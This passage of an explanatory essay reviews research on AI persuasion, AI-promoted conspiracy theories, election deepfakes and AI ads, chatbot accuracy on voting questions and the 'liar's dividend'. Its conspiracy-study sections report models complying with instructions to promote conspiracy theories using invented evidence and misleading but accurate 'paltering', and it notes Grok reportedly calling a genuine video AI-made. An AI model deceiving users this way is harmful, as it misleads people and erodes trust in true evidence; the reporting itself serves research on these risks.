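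People who are bad at recognising AI text may still be able to tell true claims from false ones. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and found that participants could not reliably distinguish news articles by six language models from articles by humans. In the European survey, people with more education and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at separating true items from false ones, but they too rated AI and human items almost alike.

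Arguments written by AI seem to be about as persuasive as arguments written by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared them directly and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. AI therefore lets a propagandist produce articles more cheaply, but probably does not make them much more persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

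Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults how much they agreed with statements about political issues. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds, and then answered again. A control group had no conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

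The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 percentage points to 9, roughly the same as that of the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Anyone can download such a model and run it without a company's safeguards. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds only 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

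The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. When told to use plenty of facts and evidence, the model moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could. The facts-and-evidence prompt also worked better than prompts to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Across prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

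Many of the additional claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training the open models for persuasion also lowered their accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points.

The evidence mostly suggests that the models did not persuade people by making false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models probably made false claims because they had to produce 25 facts in nine minutes and ran out of accurate ones. The study measured opinions about policy, though, so it doesn't establish whether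 people came to believe the false claims.

### One conspiracy theory, argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used four studies with 3,996 Americans to test directly whether a language model can change people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. The participant then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false.

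One participant gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails behind aircraft. GPT-4o's replies supported the theory with invented evidence. The participant began to write about standing up to people in power and finished with a rating of 99. The researchers then had GPT-4o correct its false claims in a second conversation, and the rating fell to 10.

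Most people moved much less than this. In the first study, researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Participants began with an average rating of about 55, which rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between those two effects is small enough to be chance. Removing the safeguards proved unnecessary, because ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations in the second study. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it.

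Large changes in belief were more common after debunking, which the averages do not show. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

People did not seem to resent the chatbot that misled them. In the first study, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and thought it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred it because it affirmed a theory they already found partly credible. Argument ratings were similar in the second study. However, Costello and colleagues later pool all four studies and report that people rated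 the debunking chatbot higher. They do not reconcile these results, so the separate ratings are safer to use. Neither set of results suggests that people noticed they were hearing many falsehoods.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, the share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, less than half the earlier effect, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them, nearly as much as before.

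The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points among these people. In the other 85% it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of its usual effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give roughly the result that the study found:

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

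If the model had always complied, the effect would have been about 7.6 instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for somewhat more than half of the reduction, and noncompliance accounts for the rest.

Paltering probably explains much of the effect that remained. To support the chemtrails theory, for example, a model could cite the facts that aircraft seed clouds with silver iodide to make rain and that the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge in experiments on controlling behaviour. Neither fact is evidence that airliners spray chemicals on people, but a user who reads both may infer that they do. Like the health minister's remark about waiting lists, both statements would pass a fact-check.

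GPT-4o also misled people with accurate claims when it was free to lie. Most of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate even in the first two studies, and the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points, almost as much as the average. In the third study, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5 points. This suggests that the instruction changed something besides the accuracy of individual claims. Perhaps it led the model to add context that weakened its own case. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the data and the most accurate conversations may have been about different theories from the rest. But if it is right, checking a chatbot's claims one by one would not fully measure how truthful it is.

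### Three models that complied and one that mostly refused

The fourth study used newer models with their normal safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. The table compares the results of all four studies when the model was told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
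| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to argue for the theory, but in most conversations it argued against it, and in others it refused. The other three models mostly followed their instructions. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half that of Gemini or Grok, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that additional lies do not increase persuasion.

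The results show that companies can build capable models that resist such instructions, as with GPT-5.2, but do not always do so. However, the researchers used only one set of prompts and did not try to overcome GPT-5.2's resistance. A determined propagandist would presumably try other wordings or another model.

### Corrections and social media posts

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. In both studies, the correction more than reversed the increase in belief. In the first, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

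The conditions for correction were almost ideal, though. The correction came within minutes, after a written notice that the AI might have used false information, and the correcting chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home has no helper who knows exactly which falsehoods they heard. The conspiracy side also never got to reply to the correction, so having the last word may have helped. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the fourth study GPT-4o also reviewed the conversations that had argued against the theories, and the effect of those conversations survived.

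The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. When Claude, Grok or Gemini had promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking had 28 times as much effect on posts as promotion, but this figure includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory and rebutted it instead. When the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect.

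People are probably more careful in public because passing on nonsense can damage their reputation. This is encouraging for social media, provided that people treat real posts the way they say they would treat imaginary ones. But it also means that false beliefs from private conversations may stay private, where fact-checkers would have little chance of noticing them.

### Does truth have an advantage?

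If true claims were generally easier to argue for, making persuasion easier might do more good than harm, because honest and dishonest people would both benefit but the honest would win more often. Some of the evidence on this comes from research on debunking. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory fairly firmly, with an average rating of about 81. A conversation with GPT-4 that presented counterevidence lowered that average by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked.

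The effect did not detectably weaken when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. When they told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, while conversations about unrelated topics such as cats and dogs lowered it by 1.4. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons had roughly 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The single messages in the British study did less well, perhaps because they did not respond to what the reader had said.

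These experiments are good evidence that many conspiracy believers respond to facts, which psychologists have often doubted. They do not establish that true claims persuade better than false ones, because the AI argued only for the true side. The studies that tested both sides suggest that people respond to whatever looks like evidence, and in a conversation of a few minutes, an invented report looks much the same as a real one.

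There is some evidence that people spot falsehoods more easily when they already know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. On the questions students had been least sure about, the model was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. The first question each student discussed was one they had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with them on that question, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

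Truth had an advantage among confident students, though the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, not a planned test. It was also a rather weak defence, since more than half of the students who were confident in the right answer gave it up after a brief chat.

Experience with an unreliable chatbot made students harder to persuade only if someone told them the correct answers. In the first experiment, they learned the answer after each discussion. By the fifth question, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for a model that had always been right. In the second experiment, nobody told them the answers, and the figures were 89% and 90%. Jones and colleagues repeated the test with 420 students, ending with the question that each student had most confidently got right. The unreliable model persuaded 21% with feedback and 48%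 without it.

People rarely get such prompt feedback in politics. Someone who asks whether a minister hid the true waiting list may not learn the answer for years, if ever. A physics student might notice that an argument about canoes makes no sense, but this person cannot work out the answer for herself. Arendt thought this was what made facts about events so vulnerable.

Truth seems to have a real advantage over falsehood, but how much depends on the circumstances. Prior knowledge, prompt correction and people's caution about what they post all help. The advantage is weak or absent when someone with no firm view asks a fluent chatbot about a subject she cannot check. The largest advantage in these experiments came from GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories, which resulted more from OpenAI's decisions than from human judgment.

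### Outside the laboratory

Most participants in these experiments received money or course credit, and they paid attention to material they might otherwise have ignored. Suppose a propagandist's chatbot reaches a million people and one in a hundred talks to it for five minutes. If it moves each of those 10,000 people by 12 points, the average change across the million is 0.12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the main practical constraint, since it is unclear how many people would hold long political conversations with an AI unless a researcher asked them to. Participants in the conspiracy studies were also unsure about their theory, which probably made them easier to persuade than people with firm views. A change in someone's rating on a slider also may not change how they vote.

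The calculation is less reassuring for popular chatbots because people already bring them questions. A company that instructed its chatbot to mislead users would not need to find an audience.

Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them at once. The best available comparison is with the British political opinions, where between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If false beliefs faded at the same rate, a 12-point rise would shrink to about 4 or 5 points.

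Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies. In the conspiracy experiments, the fourth study's models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they complied, compared with 12 to 14 for GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction. The comparison is rough because the newer models also wrote at least twice as much per conversation and had different participants, but the older figures probably underestimate how persuasive a current model would be if it complied with a request to mislead people. How often a model would comply depends on its developer, and compliance differed far too much between GPT-5.2 and its competitors to be predicted from a model's capability.

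## Has AI-generated falsehood changed elections?

A falsehood changes an election only if the result would have been different without it. For that to happen, it has to reach voters who are open to voting differently and persuade enough of them to do so.

In an invented example, the health minister's own seat has 50,000 voters. Two days before polling, a fake recording in which she admits hiding the true waiting list reaches one voter in five, or 10,000 people. Most of them made up their minds long ago, but one in ten might still switch between her and her main rival. If the recording persuades 5% of these 1,000 people, it moves 50 votes. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to her rival, so her lead shrinks by 100:

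50,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 2 = 100

The recording changes the result only if she would otherwise have won by less than 0.2% of the vote. Even this may exaggerate its effect. Some of the 50 might have left her anyway after reading the accurate figures in a newspaper, and other voters may rally to her when they learn that the recording is fake. Nobody can observe the same election without the recording, so a high view count and a surprising result do not prove that it mattered.

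### Simon and Altay on the elections of 2024

In 2023 and 2024 nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt those elections. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI had much less influence than people expected, and that earlier research on persuasion gave good reason to predict the smaller effect.

They argue that few voters are open to persuasion, because many formed party loyalties early in life, and that ordinary campaigning therefore changes few votes. A review of 40 American field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choices in general elections. One experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, which changed turnout only slightly. Another removed political ads from people's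 Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. To change an election, a propagandist with a language model would have to be much more persuasive than professional campaigners with enormous budgets.

Simon and Altay say the main bottleneck is exposure, for much the same reason that extra posts brought no extra views in the earlier cost example. They add that people who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it and already find plenty, so more of it changes little unless some demand is unmet. This is probably true of most audiences but less true of propagandists. The Russian site DC Weekly seems to have been short of suitably slanted stories until it began using AI.

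In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay also doubt that better fakes are more effective. Someone who wants to mislead voters can put a false caption on an old photograph, which is often good enough. The source usually matters more than the quality. They argue that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one shared by a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

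Several groups tried to count how much of the misinformation in these elections involved AI. Simon and Altay collected their results:

| Where | What was counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |

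Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of 2024, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected the results, though some incited hatred against politicians.

People who argue that AI-generated falsehood has changed elections most often cite Slovakia. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points. Exit polls had wrongly put Šimečka's party ahead, but pollsters interviewed people who had voted after the clip came out, so the error is not evidence that the clip changed votes. Fico's party led by about 148,000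 votes, so for the clip to explain the whole lead, roughly 74,000 people would have had to switch to it from Progressive Slovakia. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling explain Fico's victory better. Those attitudes also helped the clip spread, so it may have added to his lead, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

### What the 2024 figures could have missed

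The figures in the table cover only AI content that somebody recognised, and AI-written text is especially easy to miss. Private messages are even harder to study because researchers can read only what users share with them or what circulates in groups they can join. The Indian study is reassuring because it includes WhatsApp messages, but it covers only those that went viral in one country.

Simon and Altay accept that researchers need much better data, but reply that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces even in poor data, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument against large effects but a weak one against small effects, since polls often miss by two or three points for ordinary reasons, and an effect of half a point would disappear among those errors. Simon and Altay likewise conclude that the evidence rules out strong,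 measurable effects but not subtler ones.

A small effect can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. A confusing ballot paper in one county probably lost Al Gore more votes than that. The claim that a fake "could have" decided a very close race is weak, because the same is true of almost anything that affects voting, including the weather. Showing that the fake did decide the race requires evidence that it moved more votes than the margin.

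Simon and Altay's argument from advertising has a gap. The experiments they cite mostly tested attempts to change voters' opinions of candidates. Party loyalty makes those opinions hard to change, but it does not protect voters from lies about the election itself. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November instead of using it in the primary. Loyal Biden supporters had the most reason to take this advice. People have long spread false polling dates and locations without AI, but an imitation of a trusted voice may make such lies more convincing.

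The evidence from 2024 also predates newer models and wider use of AI. Simon and Altay suggested that language models might be more persuasive when arguing for true claims, but when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. AI fakes have also become a much larger share of what British fact-checkers examine. Exposure still limits the effect of these fakes, but the shares of 1% or 2% in the table are probably out of date.

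### A withdrawal that never happened

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake on Facebook imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. It showed the left-wing independent Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing from the race. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, which made the story easier to believe.

Like the New Hampshire call, this fake did not need to make anyone dislike the candidate. Simon and Altay write that generative AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, but the video complicates that point because it borrowed RTÉ's credibility by copying its presenters. Viewers who noticed which account had posted it had good reason to doubt it, but people scrolling through Facebook don't always check.

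Connolly denied the story at once and won with about 63% of first-preference votes, against 29% for her nearest rival. If the fake had kept one in ten of her supporters at home, she would still have won by almost two to one. The same video could have mattered in a close race, particularly if it had appeared on the morning of the vote. It was also easier to refute than most fakes, because a candidate is the best authority on whether she is still running. A health minister who denied hiding a waiting list would be much less convincing.

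In autumn 2025, ahead of Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election, Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, shared an AI-generated video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to promise pension cuts. Magyar's party won the election by a wide margin. The video did not save the government, but the government might have done even worse without it. The number of votes moved by fakes is unknown in Slovakia, Ireland and Hungary, so the election results don't show that fakes worked in Slovakia and failed in the other two.

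### Advertising in the US midterms

Most of these fakes relied on people sharing them. American campaigns can instead pay to promote AI-generated ads, and they did so on a large scale in the midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter. Spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

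The most detailed counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports at least $19.7 million of spending on AI ads by late May. By 11 October, the group had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, on which campaigns had spent more than $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). It had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

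These are minimum figures. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, and that they surely missed some. Searching for AI ads was new in 2026, so part of the increase since 2024 may reflect closer attention. But closer attention is unlikely to explain much of a rise from thousands of dollars to well over a hundred million.

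AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. AdImpact, the tracking firm that published *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds*, projected $11.6 billion of political advertising, and $187 million would be less than 2% of that. The Senate races in Ohio and Texas alone attracted about $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

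Much of the $187 million may have had nothing to do with deception. The figure includes the full amount campaigns paid to show each ad, even if AI supplied only one shot. Rogelberg notes that the uses ranged from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to generating a candidate's likeness. An AI-generated handshake misleads viewers about as much as the footage of paid models that campaigns have always used. The published totals do not separate spending on ads with such images from spending on ads with fabricated speech.

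Some ads fall between these two. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that AI let Republican campaigns show their opponents alongside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some viewers could take such a picture as a metaphor for shared politics, while others could wrongly believe it records a real meeting. Goldin's *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that AI attack ads also varied in how obviously fake they were.

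The Senate race in Texas produced a clearer case. An ad for the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," Talarico said. The crayon suggests caricature, and few viewers can have thought he really defaces Bibles that way. But viewers who recognised the picture as artificial could still have assumed that the words in the monologue were his.

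Talarico had told the Texas legislature in 2021 that God is non-binary, so Paxton could have made a similar attack with genuine footage. The fake changed the race only to the extent that it affected voters differently than that footage would have. Without most of the other AI ads, the same money would presumably have bought conventional ads in the same slots.

More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that they used AI, but this is also a poor measure of deception. Federal law did not require a notice, an AI-generated video of a handshake is harmless without one, and a fake speech can still leave a false impression even when labelled. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and public, but PolitiFact sees signs that this reluctance is fading.

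Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that candidates may have to spend their time rebutting fakes instead of presenting their policies, and that an ad may influence even voters who recognise it as AI. Both predictions are plausible, and the first effect would not show up in the vote count. Researchers cannot test either prediction with the spending and disclosure totals, nor can they use the election results, because campaigns choose where to advertise. A campaign could measure an AI ad's effect on votes by randomly assigning some areas to see it and others to see a conventional ad, then comparing how they voted. Judging by the earlier experiments, the difference would probably be small.

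### Voters who ask chatbots

Voters also question chatbots themselves, so the difficulty of getting falsehoods in front of them hardly applies. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of respondents used generative AI for news and information about politics. That share has probably risen since. *AI and Elections*, a study by the American election-integrity group States United, cites a June 2026 Pew finding that about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

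The best evidence on how this affects voters comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 adults around the July 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

The institute, part of the British government, then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants first rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. On the topics they researched, participants believed the true claims more and the false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. Their beliefs changed less on the topics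 they did not research, so the improvement did not come only from taking the test twice.

The result held even when researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. But these chatbots were still helping people with their own research, unlike the ones that researchers had told to argue for conspiracy theories. The British trials were also short, used a handful of models and took place in one country. They measured people's knowledge rather than their votes, and a chatbot could improve someone's knowledge of immigration while choosing facts that favour one party.

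Questions about candidates and voting procedures are harder for a chatbot to answer than questions about long-running policy debates, because the answers are local and change often. In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) examined answers that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave less than two weeks before the 2024 US election. They concluded that the model largely failed to give accurate and reliable information.

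States United tested newer systems in September and October 2025, asking ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register and when elections would take place in six states. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it asked a wider range of questions in three states and found no errors in 402 responses.

ChatGPT's improvement seems real, although the questions and states differed between rounds. Google's improvement is harder to interpret because in early February Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links and no text that could be false. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards none did, because the links had no accompanying text. ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 39.4% of its answers.

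Omissions were much more common than errors. When researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Arizona's list was the hardest, with at least nine candidates and more still filing. A voter who reads a partial list learns nothing false, but she may never consider the missing candidates, who are likely to be less famous. The lists may well have been more complete by November, after the parties had chosen their nominees, but any harm to little-known candidates in the primaries would already have happened.

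## Does AI make people doubt what is true?

If the recording in which the health minister admits hiding the waiting list had been genuine, she could still have told reporters that it was an AI fake. Voters might have believed her, even if nobody had ever faked a recording of her, because they know that somebody could. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) called this benefit the "liar's dividend" and argued that deepfakes make it easier for liars to escape responsibility for things that are true.

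In a passage that Liberty Nation quotes, the American legal scholars Chesney and Citron also warn that when truth becomes a matter of opinion, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent", and that this helps the authorities. A government can usually make itself heard more easily than its critics, so it gains when people stop expecting evidence to settle disputes.

Some people now think such doubt does more harm than the fakes themselves. A 2026 essay from Poynter describes a collapse of trust as the real threat from AI. If that is right, studies of how many votes a fake changed do not measure most of the damage. But the essay is right only if false denials work, or if people stop believing reports they have good reason to believe.

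### Genuine footage that people called AI

In 2025, a video of an object flying out of a White House window spread. Donald Trump's press team indicated it was real, but Trump told reporters it was "probably AI". According to Particle News, he added that if something really bad happened, he might "just blame AI". The video itself mattered little, but the remark suggests he understood how useful that excuse could be.

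During protests in Iran before the 2026 war, a video showed a man sitting peacefully in the street while heavily armed police advanced on him. *The New York Times* confirmed that it was authentic, and other people had filmed the scene from different angles. Metodo Viral reports that government supporters dismissed it anyway. It is unclear whether they convinced anyone who did not already support the government.

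Doubt can also hurt someone who is telling the truth. After the war began, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. At a press conference, a trick of the light had seemed to give him a sixth finger, a familiar flaw in early AI pictures. He then posted a genuine video from a café in which he held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) recounts that people asked why his cup was still full after a large gulp and compared his ears with those in old photographs. One detection tool rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI, while other tools disagreed. The chatbot Grok reportedly told users that the video was AI-generated. The Logical Indian reports that Grok gave contradictory answers about whether another of his videos was AI-generated.

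The 96.9% score should make people cautious about similar evidence. Days before an election for party chair, an audio clip emerged that seemed to capture John Waldron, an Oklahoma politician, making racist remarks. He denied making them and pointed out that software had rated the clip 95 to 99% synthetic. He may well have been right, but the Netanyahu video shows that a genuine recording can score that high.

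Other denials are too vague to check. In October 2026, after riots in France, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. Real and fabricated images of violence can circulate together, so he may have been right about some of them. But a viewer could take his remark as a reason to doubt any image of the riots.

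A court can order a person to testify under oath about whether a recording of them is real, but a voter cannot make a politician do so. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk from 2016 might be a deepfake, although the recording had been on YouTube for years. The judge found the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

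These cases show that people try the excuse, but not how often it succeeds. Politicians also deny what is on video without mentioning AI. Poynter's essay describes Trump repeatedly confusing Greenland with Iceland on camera, and his press secretary then telling a reporter that he hadn't. To learn what AI adds, researchers have to compare claims that something is fake with ordinary denials.

### Does the excuse work?

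*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, while some in two of the experiments watched the video. Some participants then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake.

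One version of the statement stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| Version of the claim | Written report | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
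| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

A politician's false claim of misinformation had fairly large effects, for a single short statement, on people who read about the scandal. In the first experiment, 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% said so after the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile to the politician.

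This is good evidence that lying about a scandal can help a politician, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. Politicians could call a newspaper story false even if deepfakes did not exist. Deepfakes were supposed to discredit video evidence, but falsely claiming misinformation failed against video in three of four tests. In another experiment, the false claim won more support than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but did not do significantly better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars may therefore gain no more today than they did in the past. They also suggest that plain denials may work better now than they used to, which their study could not test.

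It is also unclear whether the politicians benefited because people doubted the story. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had said the offensive words. Among people who saw no response, 44% believed so, compared with about 35% of those who saw either false claim. The earlier experiments used vaguer questions and mostly found no clear change in belief. Some people may have believed the story and still liked a politician who stood up to the press.

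The experiments ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results for video may be out of date. A newer study, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found that politicians can successfully discredit genuine video. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, more than 180 people watched real videos of politicians whose slurred speech suggested they had been drinking. Politicians who called the video a deepfake got higher ratings for competence, leadership and credibility than those who apologised, and viewers were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

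This does not quite contradict the American results. An apology confirms that the video is real, so a politician who apologises may do worse than one who says nothing. Slurred speech is also easier to explain away than a clear sentence, since viewers know that editing can slow down a voice. The study is a reason to stop assuming that politicians can't dismiss real videos as fake, but it is too small to show how much easier this has become.

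### How much doubt is reasonable?

It is reasonable for a person to become less sure that what she sees is real as fakes become more common. Suppose a viewer judges 90% of genuine clips and 50% of fake ones to be real. If she watches 1,000 clips, of which 10 are fake, she accepts 891 of the 990 genuine clips and 5 of the fakes. So 891 of the 896 clips she accepts, or about 99%, are genuine.

If 300 of the 1,000 clips are fake, she accepts 630 genuine clips and 150 fakes, so only 81% of the clips that look real to her are genuine. She should be less confident in them than before, even though her ability to spot fakes and the quality of the fakes haven't changed. The same calculation applies to the clips she rejects.

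| Share of clips that are fake | Genuine share of clips that look real | Genuine share of clips that look fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 30% | 81% | 32% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |

When fakes are rare, almost every clip a viewer dismisses is genuine, so her suspicion makes her miss a lot of true information and avoid very few falsehoods. If half the clips are fake, she is usually right to dismiss the ones that look wrong. But if fakes improved until they passed as real 90% of the time, as genuine clips do, she could no longer use a clip's appearance to judge whether it was real. With 30% fakes, she could then be only 70% sure of a clip that looked real.

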